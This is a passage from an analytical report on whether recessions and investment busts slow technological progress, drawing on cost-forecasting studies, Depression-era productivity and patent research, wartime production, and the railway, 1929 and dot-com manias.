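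To test the model, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each from only six years of data and up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The model fit well once they let 63 percent of each year's shock recur in the next year. In that version, a bust does more damage than the initial shock. The 0.30 shock to solar panels would grow to 0.49, or almost five years of normal progress.

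The 63 percent figure probably overstates the effect of a shock. Farmer and Lafond chose it to match the size of the errors, but the average over the individual technologies was about 25 percent. Some of that 25 percent could also come from how the data were compiled, because averaging prices over a year makes neighbouring years look more alike than they are.

Most of the series have only 15 or 20 points, too few for the standard test of whether shocks are permanent. Farmer and Lafond instead compared forecasts, and a random walk was more accurate than a straight line, especially a few years ahead. Lafond and colleagues also found that a model in changes usually fit the data better than a model in levels. These results count against a general tendency to return to the earlier trend after a shock. But both studies model all shocks as draws from one distribution, regardless of cause, so they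 could miss a recovery that happens only after recessions.

MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a post by a Californian institute that studies risks from AI, describes a single well-documented case, hard drives. The cost of storage had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while, then stayed comparatively flat through the end of MIRI's data. That looks worse than a lasting loss, because under the random walk prices would have started falling at the old rate again. The shock lasted a few months and prices stayed off the trend for years, though a flood is not a recession and a slowdown may have been coming anyway.

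### How much noise a bust has to exceed

Ordinary shocks to cost are large enough to hide much of the damage from a bust. The next table lists Farmer and Lafond's estimates of drift and shock size for seven technologies. The last column gives the share of years in which cost would not fall even without a bust, if shocks are normally distributed.

| Technology | Average yearly change in cost | Standard deviation of yearly shocks (logarithm) | Years without progress by chance |
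|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −39% | 0.24 | 2% |
| Hard drives | −44% | 0.32 | 4% |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | −36% | 0.38 | 12% |
| DNA sequencing | −57% | 0.83 | 16% |
| Wind turbines | −4% | 0.05 | 21% |
| Solar panels | −10% | 0.15 | 25% |
| Primary aluminium | −2% | 0.08 | 40% |

Solar panels make no progress in one normal year in four, so a recession that stopped their progress for a year would look normal. A one-year halt would stand out only for transistors and hard drives, and even for those a single case would prove little.

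These shocks affect a Singularity forecast less than one might expect. Using the transistor figures, for a threshold that the trend reaches in 20 years, the forecast has a standard deviation of 1.33 on the logarithmic scale, or 2.7 years of progress, so the date is uncertain by about five years either way. This calculation holds only if the drift stays constant, but the drift for central processors mostly disappeared after 2005.

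Farmer and Lafond found that at long horizons, actual progress was on average slightly slower than forecast. The bias was statistically detectable only beyond 11 years, where few technologies have enough data for a test. The random walk has also not become the standard method. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies that extrapolate technology trends and found that growth curves, which include S-curves, were still widely used alongside time-series models.

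### Did information technology grow faster than exponentially?

The random walk assumes a constant average rate of improvement, whereas Kurzweil originally claimed that the rate rises. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested Kurzweil's claim on six data series, which track the performance and the performance per dollar of storage, transmission and calculation. Five of the series go back to the nineteenth century. The data came from earlier work by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

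They fitted a family of curves with an adjustable shape parameter λ:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

As λ approaches zero, this becomes plain exponential growth. With λ above zero, growth is slower than exponential. With λ below zero, it is hyperbolic, and the formula gives infinity at the date when the bracket reaches zero. The best-fitting λ was below zero by a statistically significant margin for all six measures, so the tests rejected plain exponential growth.

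Nagy and colleagues could not say what should replace the simple exponential. Besides the hyperbolic curve, they tried Kurzweil's double exponential and a kinked line, meaning one exponential followed by another with a different rate. They scored each curve on how closely it fitted the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. The kinked line scored better than the hyperbolic curve on five of the six measures, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbolic curve on four, but the differences were too small for a ranking. The curves nearly coincide within the data but diverge widely after the last data point. The hyperbolic fits also give dates when performance would become infinite, but with errors so wide that they considered the dates meaningless.

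A century of data on storage, transmission and calculation is compatible with both continual acceleration and a single speed-up, so it does not settle the disagreement between Kurzweil and Nordhaus.

Two features of the test limit what it can show about busts. Nagy and colleagues kept only record-breaking values, so the series can never fall, and a depression could appear only as a longer wait for the next record. They also assumed that errors eventually fade, though they allowed them to persist for some years. If shocks are instead permanent, as in the random walk, a run of good ones can bend a line upward without any change in the underlying rate, which makes the rejection of exponential growth less secure. All six measures bend the same way, which makes pure luck less likely, but the three pairs overlap heavily.

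### How widely improvement rates differ

Magee and his colleagues at MIT have measured long-run performance in about 30 technological domains, defining each by a function and the body of knowledge behind it. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, report improvement rates of 3 to 65 percent a year. At 3 percent, performance doubles every 23 years and roughly triples in 40. At 65 percent, it doubles every 17 months and grows about 500-million-fold in 40 years. Exponential improvement is thus common well beyond computing, as Kurzweil claimed, but few other technologies improve as fast as computing.

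Basnet and Magee offer a model of why the rates differ. In it, inventors combine existing ideas into new ones, which become available for further combinations, so the stock of ideas grows exponentially in every domain. Domains differ in how easily designers can use those ideas. If changing one component disturbs many others, engineers must solve the side effects before they gain anything. Chips that process information can consist of nearly independent modules, but machines that carry power cannot because their parts have to match each other and share weight, space and heat. Domains also differ in how much performance improves when designers change a basic dimension, such as the size of a component.

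The measured domains cover less than 15 percent of American patents. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) sorts 97 percent of patents into 1,757 domains and estimates a rate for each from how central its patents are in the citation network, an indicator calibrated on the 30 measured domains. The estimates range from 1.9 percent a year, for mechanical hair removal and skin treatment, to 228.8 percent, for software that manages networks of servers and their clients. The highest estimates are uncertain because they are far above the fastest measured rate of 65 percent and are for software, where direct measurements hardly exist.

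Singh and colleagues also describe Magee's earlier finding that performance kept improving exponentially even in domains where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. They infer that Moore's law does not depend on research effort, which would support Jurvetson. That inference goes well beyond the evidence, because patent counts follow research spending only loosely, and uneven growth in patenting is a much milder event than a collapse in funding.

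### Which technologies get into the data

These databases include only technologies whose costs somebody recorded year after year, and those are mostly products that succeeded. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed the 13 that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power, crude oil and refined sugar. Lafond and colleagues kept only products whose output had grown, and they warn of strong sample bias because their series come from published experience curves.

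These choices suit a study of how to forecast improving technologies, but they exclude the worst outcomes of busts. A firm that went bankrupt in a depression before finishing a promising machine leaves no data series, and a product that lost its market after five years leaves one too short to include.

Farmer and Lafond randomly discarded half of their 53 technologies, thousands of times, to check whether their results depended on the selection. The results barely changed, so no small group of products drives the findings. However, this test provides no information about technologies that were never in the sample.

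The choice of measure can also make progress look smoother than it was. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) reports a faster-than-exponential trend in small arms that lasted 800 years, through many wars and economic collapses. Yet projectile energy, an obvious measure of a weapon, follows no such trend over the same centuries. The trend appears in a composite of several attributes, using a formula the study derived from the historical data. A smooth result is weaker evidence about history when the researcher has more freedom to shape the measure.

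The largest statistical tests of technological progress have very little data on the effect of a deep slump. Farmer and Lafond class 39 of their 53 technologies as chemicals, a group that includes metals. Most of those series come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, and they typically span ten to twenty years. They therefore cover the long post-war expansion and stop just before the oil shock of 1973 and the recession that followed.

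## Studies of depressions, wars and recessions

Cost records for individual technologies cover almost no deep slumps, so the best evidence on those comes from economic historians. They have worked mainly on the Great Depression in the United States, where output fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933. Some of them think technology progressed unusually well in the 1930s.

### Productivity growth in the 1930s

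In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003), the economist Alexander Field argued that American businesses adopted new technology faster between 1929 and 1941 than in any comparable period of the country's history. He added that those years produced a stock of partly used ideas, which firms exploited in the 1950s and 1960s.

He measured progress by total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Economists calculate its growth as a remainder:

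growth of total factor productivity = growth of output − α × growth of capital − (1 − α) × growth of labour

α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, about 23 percent in the United States at the time. If working hours and the stock of machines and buildings both grow by 1 percent while output grows by 3 percent, the remaining 2 percent counts as productivity growth. This remainder includes every reason the same inputs produce more, from better machines to better-run railways.

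Estimates of productivity growth depend heavily on the years compared. In a slump, factories keep machines and staff that they don't fully use, so measured productivity falls, then rises again in the recovery even without new inventions. Field therefore compared years near economic peaks. John Kendrick, whose 1961 data he used, had compared 1929 with 1937 and found growth of 1.6 percent a year, slower than the 2 percent of the 1920s. But 14 percent of the labour force was still unemployed in 1937. Field moved the end point to 1941, when unemployment had fallen to 9.9 percent, and found growth of 2.27 percent a year.

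For both figures to hold, productivity must have grown by about 3.6 percent a year from 1937 to 1941, so slightly more than half of the gain since 1929 came in those four years. Field argues against the obvious explanation, rearmament, on the grounds that only 2.5 percent of the military spending of 1941–45 had taken place by the end of 1941, and that lessons from arms factories could not have reached the rest of the economy so quickly.

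He also has direct evidence that research continued. American companies founded an average of 66 research laboratories a year between 1919 and 1928 and 73 a year between 1929 and 1936. Manufacturers employed 10,918 research scientists and engineers in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. Between 1929 and 1933, while other employment collapsed, research staff grew by 73 percent.

This looks like strong support for Jurvetson's view that innovation is exogenous to the economy, but Field would agree only in part. He thinks that chemicals, aviation, electrical machinery and long-distance telephony advanced largely independently of the Depression, and he calls the timing partly luck. He ties other gains to the slump. Railways could not raise money for new equipment, so their managers looked for ways to get more out of what they had, and the industry's productivity growth rose from 1.6 percent a year in the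 1920s to 2.9 percent. Governments built roads, raising the value of streets and highways from 6.5 percent of the private capital stock in 1929 to 10.7 percent in 1941, which made trucking and shopkeeping more productive.

### A lower estimate

Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, recalculated the figures for 38 industries and found less growth. Their main correction was for education. Kendrick had allowed for workers moving into better-paid occupations, but not for workers within an occupation becoming better schooled. The share of Americans aged 14 to 17 enrolled in high school rose from 11 percent in 1900 to 68 percent in 1938. If a bookkeeper of 1941 produced more than a bookkeeper of 1929 because she had stayed at school longer, the extra output should be counted under labour instead of in the remainder. They also measured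 the services that equipment provides each year instead of its value, which raises the contribution of capital.

| Period | Field, using Kendrick's data | Field, using Robert Solow's data of 1957 | Bakker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1919–29 | 1.97% | 0.78% | |
| 1929–41 | 2.27% | 2.36% | 1.86% |
| 1941–48 | 1.51% | 0.89% | |
| 1948–60 | | | 1.98% |
| 1960–73 | | | 2.21% |

The table gives yearly growth in total factor productivity. Solow's figures leave out farming. The last two figures in the right-hand column come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose methods Bakker and colleagues copied for the earlier years.

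On these estimates, the decades after the war replace the 1930s in first place. Field had meanwhile argued in a later book that even 1941 was not a true peak, since unemployment was three times its 1929 level, and had raised his growth estimate for the 1930s by nearly half a percentage point a year to correct for this. Bakker and colleagues reject the correction. Better unemployment figures, which do not count people on government relief work as jobless, put the 1941 rate at 6 percent. Hourly earnings in manufacturing rose by 10.6 percent that year, as expected in an economy already close to full capacity. They calculate that only a correction as large as Field's would return the 1930s to first place.

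This argument about rank matters little for the question of busts, because growing for twelve years at 1.86 percent instead of 1.98 percent leaves productivity only 1.4 percent lower. Bakker and colleagues still find that productivity grew faster in 1929–41 than in any earlier period they studied, going back to 1899, although manufacturing productivity grew faster in the 1920s. Neither side finds that the Depression slowed American productivity growth over the decade as a whole, but neither can say how fast productivity would have grown without it.

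### Patents in counties where banks failed

Researchers cannot tell from national figures how America would have fared without the slump, so some have compared places that suffered more with places that suffered less, using local bank failures as a natural experiment.

In *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?* (2014), Ramana Nanda and Tom Nicholas studied companies with research laboratories. Firms in counties with more bank distress produced fewer and less important patents, and the damage was greatest in industries that needed a lot of capital. The national effect was limited, because many research-intensive firms were in counties whose banks were less distressed, or in industries that depended less on outside money.

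Inventors who worked outside firms received about 70 percent of American patents in the 1920s. They either sold their patents or tried to start a business. They rarely borrowed from banks and instead raised money from wealthy people nearby, whom local bankers often introduced to them.

Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti (2022), in *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation*, followed both groups through 1.4 million patents that Americans filed between 1910 and 1949. They called a county "hit" if at least one of its banks suspended business between 1930 and 1933, which was true of 71 percent of counties. Then they compared the change in patenting after 1929 in hit counties with the change in other counties of the same state. In simplified form, the regression is:

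log(patents) = county effect + state-and-decade effect + β × (hit county, after 1929)

The county effect removes lasting differences, such as the gap between Chicago and a farming county. The state-and-decade effect removes anything that affected a whole state in a given decade, such as a new law. The coefficient β measures the remaining extra change in the hit counties. The method assumes that both groups would have moved in parallel without the Depression. This cannot be proved, but they did move in parallel before 1930.

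Patenting by independent inventors fell 13 percent more in the hit counties, and the gap was still there 70 years later, which makes it a lasting loss in the terms used earlier. Total patenting by firms did not change, because a rise at large established firms offset a fall at new ones. The rise was greatest among young and inexperienced inventors, the same kind of people who had stopped patenting independently. Babina and colleagues infer that large firms hired inventors who could no longer find backers.

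They think the cause was a lack of finance, because the pattern also appears when they measure local damage by falling land values, which impoverished the people who backed inventors. It doesn't appear when they use unemployment or falling retail sales. So the loss of capital probably hurt invention in these counties more than weak demand did.

The lost patents were mostly minor ones. *Crisis Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, 2020), an earlier version of the study, found no observable change in total later citations, a common measure of a patent's importance. Chicago had the highest rate of bank failure of any American city. Inventors and firms in its county filed 29 percent fewer patents in the 1930s than in the 1920s, but the 1930s patents collected 34 percent more citations.

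The Depression seriously harmed independent invention while corporate laboratories were expanding, which helps to reconcile the bank studies with Field. Between the 1920s and the 1930s, independent patents nationwide fell from 227,000 to 133,000, while firms' patents rose from 156,000 to 172,000. The total fell by about a fifth.

It is unclear how much of that fall the Depression caused. Independent patents fell by 41 percent nationally, and the 13 percent gap between counties accounts for only a minor part of that. The rest could come from the long shift of research into firms or from effects of the Depression that reached every county. Comparing counties can't separate these two causes, because the comparison removes any change common to all of them. Bank suspensions are also a crude measure of the credit shortage. Mitchener and Richardson, in *Bank Lending and Deposit Crunches during the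 Great Depression*, attribute about a third of the fall in bank lending between 1929 and 1932 to surviving banks that cut their loans during panics, more than twice the share they attribute to bank failures. Some counties counted as unharmed probably lost much of their credit too, so the true effect on inventors may be larger than the estimate.

### War production and the cost of making things

Wars disturb an economy differently, because governments suddenly order enormous quantities of certain goods and then stop. These orders help researchers separate the effect of experience (Wright's law) from the effect of time (Moore's law), which they could not do with the peacetime cost records.

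In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer used the American war effort of the 1940s to separate the effect of experience on costs from that of time. The military ordered aircraft, ships and weapons because it needed them, not because they had become cheaper. Output also rose and fell too abruptly to follow a steady exponential path, so experience and elapsed time no longer moved together. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer attribute the fall in costs about equally to experience and to a time trend independent of production.

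If that split held in peacetime, a bust would slow the fall in costs but not stop it. For the solar panels discussed earlier, three years at half the old annual output would cut costs by about 22 percent, compared with 30 percent under the purely time-driven law and 12 percent under the purely experience-driven law. Panels would end up costing about 12 percent more than they would have without the bust. The wartime split may not carry over to peacetime, though. Factories making bombers for the first time had much more to learn than a mature industry has, and the time trend could include techniques that one factory borrowed from another.

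The most famous wartime productivity gains were exceptions. Labour productivity in airframe factories rose by 160 percent between early 1942 and late 1944, and within ten months shipyards halved the hours needed to build a Victory ship, a standard cargo vessel. But output per hour across the munitions industries rose by only about 25 percent between 1939 and 1944, according to official estimates that Field cites.

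Elsewhere the war seems to have held progress back. It took skilled workers, managers and new equipment away from civilian industries, whose output per hour fell in 1942 and 1943 and showed little net gain over the war. Productivity growth in the telephone industry dropped from 2 percent a year in 1929–41 to 0.5 percent in 1941–48. Field therefore thinks that the foundations of post-war prosperity were mostly in place before Pearl Harbor. Computing, by contrast, improved much faster from the mid-1940s, so the lack of a visible slowdown in Kurzweil's chart during the two world wars does not mean that war left technical progress in general unharmed.

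### Does output return to its old path?

The test of Kurzweil's claim that the economy "snaps back" after a recession is whether output returns to its old trend. Passing its old peak is not enough, because in a growing economy output eventually does that after almost any kind of damage.

The two models that Farmer and Lafond compared for technology costs also apply here. If output follows a fixed trend line, growth after a recession should be unusually fast until output returns to the line, whereas if output follows a random walk with drift, growth should merely return to normal. Economists can test this by estimating what fraction of the gap closes each year. An estimate of a fifth means that the economy returns to its trend fairly quickly, and an estimate of zero means that it never does.

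In *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series* (1982), Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser tested 14 annual American series for random walks. The series began between 1860 and 1909 and ended in 1970. Nelson and Plosser could not reject a random walk for any series except unemployment, and output was among the 13 that remained. This result challenged the usual view of recessions as temporary dips below a steady trend.

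However, failing to reject the random walk does not prove it. If output closed a tenth of its gap from trend each year, closing half the gap would take between six and seven years, and a few decades of data contain too few such episodes to distinguish slow recovery from none. Pierre Perron also showed, in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (1989), that the answer depends heavily on how the test treats the 1929 crash. When he allowed the trend line one sudden drop in 1929, he could reject the random walk for 11 of the 14 series. Later researchers criticised him for choosing the date after seeing the data, and found weaker results for many of the series when a computer chose it.

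According to Perron, ordinary recessions behave as Kurzweil describes, but the Great Depression, the example Kurzweil chose, lowered the whole trend line.

American productivity after 1929 fits Kurzweil's view better. In Kendrick's data, which Field reports, output per hour grew by 2.36 percent a year in 1919–29, 2.48 percent in 1929–41 and 2.17 percent in 1941–48. Compounding these rates puts output per hour in 1948 within about 0.1 percent of its 1919–29 trend, although it falls about 3 percent short if farms are excluded.

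Total output is harder to judge, partly because statisticians keep changing how they measure it. Newer national accounts, which update their price weights every year, show faster growth after 1929 than older ones, so the recovery looks more complete. Bakker and colleagues prefer fixed weights for 1930–42, because yearly updating can introduce errors when prices swing as widely as they did then. Even on the most favourable figures, the recovery was slow. Twelve years after the crash, 6 to 10 percent of American workers were still unemployed, depending on how one counts people on relief work.

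The recession of 2007–09 had a larger effect on total output. According to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, output grew about 3 percent a year from 1990 to 2007 and about 1.7 percent a year from 2007 to 2019. By 2019, it was roughly 15 percent below where the earlier growth rate would have put it. That gap is too large to call a temporary dip and looks more like a drop in the growth rate. The recession did not cause all of it, since the large post-war generation began to retire in those years, which would have slowed growth anyway.

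*Growth Dynamics: The Myth of Economic Recovery* (2008), by Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena, covers 190 countries from 1960 to 2001. Cerra and Saxena estimated how growth changes in the years after a crisis and added up the changes to get the effect on the level of output. On average, output fell by about 4 percent after a currency crisis and about 7.5 percent after a banking crisis, and ten years later countries had recovered less than one percentage point of the loss.

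This is the most direct evidence against Kurzweil's statement, but it may overstate the losses because crises often follow booms. If a boom had already lifted output above a sustainable level, a trend line fitted to the boom years will be too high.

In *Inflation and Activity* (2015), Olivier Blanchard, Eugenio Cerutti and Lawrence Summers also studied ordinary recessions, 122 in 23 countries. Output stayed below its earlier trend after a high proportion of them, and after some it also grew more slowly, so the gap widened. They warn that slower growth may instead be the cause of a recession, since people who come to expect slower technical progress may cut their spending and bring one on.

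In *Hysteresis and Business Cycles* (2023), Cerra, Antonio Fatás and Saxena reviewed this literature on hysteresis, the economists' term for lasting effects of a temporary event. They conclude that the traditional separation between a trend set by technology and a cycle set by spending does not fit the evidence.

A permanent loss of 7.5 percent of output sets an economy that grows by 2.5 percent a year back about three years, which barely changes a forecast four decades ahead. The evidence that recessions also lower the growth rate afterward is weaker.

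### How a recession could slow technology

A slump can cause a lasting loss of output without affecting technology. Firms that build fewer factories in a slump have fewer afterward, and people who are out of work for years lose skills. But economists have also proposed that slumps can cause lasting losses through their effect on technology.

*Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence* (2019), by Diego Anzoategui, Diego Comin, Mark Gertler and Joseba Martinez, presents a model in which inventing a technology and putting it to use are separate activities. Firms spend money on both in the hope of later profits. When demand falls, expected profits fall too, so firms spend less on research and take longer to adopt existing technologies. Productivity then grows more slowly because less new technology reaches production. Since each year's technology builds on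 the last, the shortfall remains after demand has recovered.

In the model, a cut in research hardly affects productivity during the recession itself, because new ideas take years to reach production, but a cut in adoption lowers productivity much sooner. In a sample of some two dozen technologies from Britain and the United States, the four economists found that firms had taken up new production technologies more slowly in recessions. When they fitted the whole model to American data, they attributed a significant part of the productivity slowdown after 2008 to the fall in demand.

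American companies spend more on research in expansions and less in recessions, a pattern economists call pro-cyclical. This puzzled some economists, because a recession ought to be a good time for research, when engineers have fewer orders to fill. Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian economist, thought of depressions as periods of useful adjustment. A recent model by Gustavo Manso and colleagues, which Babina and colleagues cite, also implies that downturns push firms toward more exploratory work. Research spending can therefore fall while the remaining research becomes more original, a change that total spending would not show.

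The timing of the last slowdown is a problem for the theory. Gilbert Cette, John Fernald and Benoît Mojon argue in *The Pre-Great Recession Slowdown in Productivity* (2016) that productivity growth in advanced economies had weakened before the crisis began. Anzoategui and his co-authors accept this, but attribute the earlier part of the slowdown to research that had become less productive in the early 2000s and the later part mainly to slow adoption of new technology. That split depends on their model, and a different model could produce a different one.

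The 1930s are even harder to reconcile with the idea that research follows demand. The number of researchers nearly tripled between 1933 and 1940, despite the worst slump in modern American history. One reason is that large companies paid for research mostly out of their own profits. According to Field, RCA, DuPont, General Electric and other leaders in research were profitable again well before the war. Another reason is that corporate laboratories were still new and had a lot of room to grow. Their expansion may have outweighed the damage from the Depression, in which case research would have grown even faster without it. The county comparisons suggest this, at least for firms and inventors who needed outside money.

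A bust seems to do the most harm to research that depends on continued outside funding, and the least to research that a profitable company funds itself. Jurvetson's remark that research does not dry up in a recession is true of the laboratories of the 1930s but not of the independent inventors, who supplied most American patents when the Depression began.

### Limits of the measures

Total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth that measured inputs don't explain, so estimates of it change when the inputs are measured better. Bakker and colleagues' corrections for schooling and equipment removed almost a fifth of the estimated growth for 1929–41, although the technology of the period was the same. The measure also gives most weight to large industries. Shops and wholesalers contributed more to American productivity growth between 1899 and 1941 than any other sector, largely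 because of their size, but they ranked only 24th of 38 in their own rate of growth.

Economists have to compare business-cycle peaks that lie years apart to exclude the effect of idle factories, so they can barely detect short interruptions. If American engineers had achieved nothing from 1930 to 1932 and caught up by 1941, Field's comparison would give the same result.

Patents are dated, so they are better suited to short periods, but they vary enormously in value, and many improvements are never patented. Citations correct for this only partly. The split between independent inventors and firms depends on who owned the patent when the government granted it, so an inventor who had already sold the idea to a company is counted as part of that company.

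None of these measures can replace a record of what machines could do. Field and Bakker et al. found rapid productivity growth in the same years that Nordhaus found almost no progress in computing. Both findings can be right because office equipment was a small part of the economy.

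## Technology investment manias and what followed them

In an investment mania, a new technology attracts far more money than its early earnings can justify. The bust that follows hits hardest in the industry whose machines are improving, so it tests the resilience of technology more directly than a general slump does. Assessing each case requires share prices and investment figures, which show how the firms fared, and some measure of what the machines could do.

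### British railways in the 1840s

In 1840s Britain, a railway company needed Parliament's permission for each new line because it had to force landowners to sell. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, reports that Parliament authorised 91 miles of railway in 1843, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Companies never built some of these lines, but the network still tripled, from 2,148 miles in 1844 to 6,621 in 1850. In 1847 investors spent £43.9 million on construction, about 7.3 percent of British output. The same share of the American economy in 2009 would have been about $1.1 trillion.

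The best-known index of railway shares fell 64 percent between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849, according to *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko 2012). Investment in construction peaked two years after share prices, because a half-finished line earned nothing and shareholders preferred small returns to none. It then fell by 78 percent, to £9.7 million in 1852.

The losses came mostly from bad forecasts. Promoters had promised lines that would cost about £20,000 a mile and take in £2,000 a mile each year. The new lines cost 50 to 100 percent more and seem to have taken in £1,000 to £1,500 a mile each year. So each £100 invested brought in £2.50 to £5 a year before running costs, instead of the £10 investors expected.

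Gareth Campbell, an economist at Queen's University Belfast, disputes that there was a bubble. He compared railway shares with other shares week by week and found that dividends, growth and risk explained the prices of both equally well. That is good evidence that investors valued railways the same way as other companies. It doesn't show that their expectations of growth were sensible, and Odlyzko argues that reliable traffic figures were available to anyone who wanted to check.

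*Time is money* (Leunig 2006) examines train speeds in England and Wales from 1843 to 1912. Stagecoaches in 1836 had averaged 7.8 miles an hour, measured in a straight line between towns. Trains averaged about 20 miles an hour in 1850, 23 in 1870 and 28 in 1910. These figures include no average for the early 1840s, so they do not show whether the railway mania made trains faster. After the crash, speed rose by only 0.7 percent a year for two decades, and on minor routes it hardly rose.

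Most of the benefit came from the spread of railways to places that had relied on coaches or walking, which slowed but didn't stop. The network reached 15,537 miles in 1870, according to *The Railway Mania of the 1860s*, though another burst of speculative finance helped. The industry's revenue rose every year from 1843 to 1857, including during the crash. Leunig estimates that railways accounted for about a sixth of the economy's productivity growth between 1843 and 1912.

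### Electricity and radio around 1929

Thomas Edison opened the first commercial power station in New York in 1882. *Electric Light and Power*, a National Bureau of Economic Research study, reports that production costs fell as the industry advanced, until electricity began to displace coal and oil as a source of power and heat. By 1930 about two-thirds of American homes had electricity, and electric motors supplied most of the power in factories. Regular commercial radio broadcasting had begun only in 1920.

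The share boom of the late 1920s inflated only a few sectors, judging by the industry charts in Novel Investor's *1929 Crash*. An index of all American shares rose 217 percent from the start of 1924 to September 1929, then fell 79 percent by the end of 1932. Electricity and radio shares fell further. The Dow Jones index of utility shares fell by about 89 percent between September 1929 and July 1932. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) fell 98 percent, from $114.75 to $2.50, according to Global Financial Data's *RCA and the Roaring Twenties*. Kolster Radio, which made receivers, rose from $10 to $95 in two years and filed for bankruptcy in 1930. Private power companies cut construction spending by more than four-fifths between 1930 and 1933.

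A simple measure of a power station's efficiency is the weight of coal it burns per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Edison's station burned about 10 pounds. American government statistics put the national average at about 3.0 pounds in 1920, 1.7 in 1929, 1.5 in 1932 and 1.3 in 1940. The average fell by about 6 percent a year in the 1920s, 4 percent a year in the worst of the Depression, and less than 2 percent a year for the rest of the 1930s.

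The efficiency gains from 1929 to 1932 may overstate technical progress, because companies could leave their oldest stations idle when demand fell, which raises the average even without better engineering. The slowdown after 1932 is more likely due to the collapse in construction than to a physical limit. Better designs come into use through new power stations, and companies had almost stopped building them. Steam plants can never turn all of their heat into electricity, but at 1.3 pounds of coal per kilowatt-hour they were only about 20 percent efficient, and Visualizing Energy's *Power plant efficiency since 1900* gives an American average of 39 percent for 2023.

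Radio had no such slowdown. Radio Broadcast, a trade magazine, argued around the start of 1930 that the crash was not to blame for the industry's troubles. It estimated that about half of American homes already had a set, that several million others would never be able to afford one, and that manufacturers could supply every remaining buyer within a few years. This forecast that radio's S-curve was about to flatten came too early. The census found a radio in about 40 percent of households in 1930 and 83 percent in 1940, after manufacturers had turned to small, cheap sets.

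RCA survived too. Time reported a profit of nearly $2 million for the third quarter of 1937, when the shares were trading at around $8. Shareholders who had bought at the peak had lost more than nine-tenths of their money by then, although most American homes had a radio.

### The internet and telecommunications, 2000–2002

In the late 1990s telecommunications companies laid fibre-optic cable across the United States, and in 2000 and 2001 European companies bought radio spectrum for third-generation mobile phones. Excluding losses that existed only on the stock market, Odlyzko calls these the two largest real investment disasters of the internet boom, each costing around 100 billion dollars or euros.

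The Nasdaq Composite fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. Shares in Corning, the largest maker of optical fibre, fell by about 99 percent. WorldCom, one of the biggest long-distance carriers, filed what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. American telecommunications companies roughly halved their capital spending between 2000 and 2003, and chipmakers worldwide did the same between 2000 and 2002.

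Transistor density kept rising. The first Pentium 4, then Intel's main processor for personal computers, came out in November 2000 with 42 million transistors on 217 square millimetres of silicon, or 0.19 million per square millimetre. The January 2002 version had about 0.38 million per square millimetre, and the February 2004 version had 1.1 million. Density rose nearly sixfold in a little over three years, while doubling every two years would have tripled it. Some of the gain came from adding memory, which packs more tightly than other circuits. But there is no sign of a pause, and the industry moved to a new generation of smaller transistors in 2001, 2003 and 2005, on its usual schedule.

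Intel's revenue fell by about a fifth in 2001, yet it spent nearly as much on research as in 2000 and more on factories.

Internet traffic also grew through the crash. Odlyzko estimated that American internet backbones carried 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month at the end of 2000 and 80,000 to 140,000 at the end of 2002. By these estimates, traffic doubled each year, as it had in the late 1990s. By 2008, growth had slowed to between 50 and 60 percent a year.

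The companies carrying this traffic went bankrupt even though it grew quickly, because many had planned for much faster growth. WorldCom's internet subsidiary claimed that traffic was doubling every 100 days, and an American government report repeated the claim in 1998. At that pace, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold in three years, compared with eightfold if it doubled every year. Investors were right that traffic was growing exponentially, but they lost most of their money because they overestimated the rate.

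Fibre is the exception to the good record. *Capacity Trends and Limits of Optical Communication Networks* (2012), by René-Jean Essiambre and Robert Tkach of Bell Labs, reported that the capacity of a single fibre had increased about 10,000-fold over three decades, but only about tenfold in the last one. Capacity must therefore have grown about 1,000-fold in the first two decades, doubling every two years, before slowing to a doubling every three years. The worked example at the start of this report has the same slowdown.

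The timing suggests that the bust caused at least part of the slowdown in capacity per fibre. Carriers had so much unused cable that they could add capacity by switching on another fibre instead of buying equipment to send more data down the first one. Equipment suppliers lost their customers, and Lucent, which then owned Bell Labs, cut most of its workforce. But engineers had also used up the easiest gains, which came from sending many colours of light down one fibre. The next large step needed fast signal-processing chips that were not available until around 2010.

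### Kurzweil's forecast of January 2001

Kurzweil published *The Law of Accelerating Returns* ten months into the crash, with a section titled "The Double Exponential Growth of the Economy During the 1990s Was Not a Bubble". Because the essay is dated and contains numbers, it is a better test of his method than any chart drawn afterwards.

Kurzweil did not expect share prices to triple at once, but he thought his exponential view would spread among investors over "the next several years" and lift the market strongly. He also expected shares in online marketplaces to recover strongly. The S&P 500 index of large American companies stood at 1,366 at the end of January 2001, and by October 2002 it had fallen another 43 percent. It reached three times its January 2001 level in April 2021, but after inflation, and leaving out dividends, it still had not tripled by the end of 2025.

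His forecast of shallow, short recessions was half right. The 2001 recession lasted eight months and barely reduced output, but the next one lasted eighteen months and cut output by about 4 percent.

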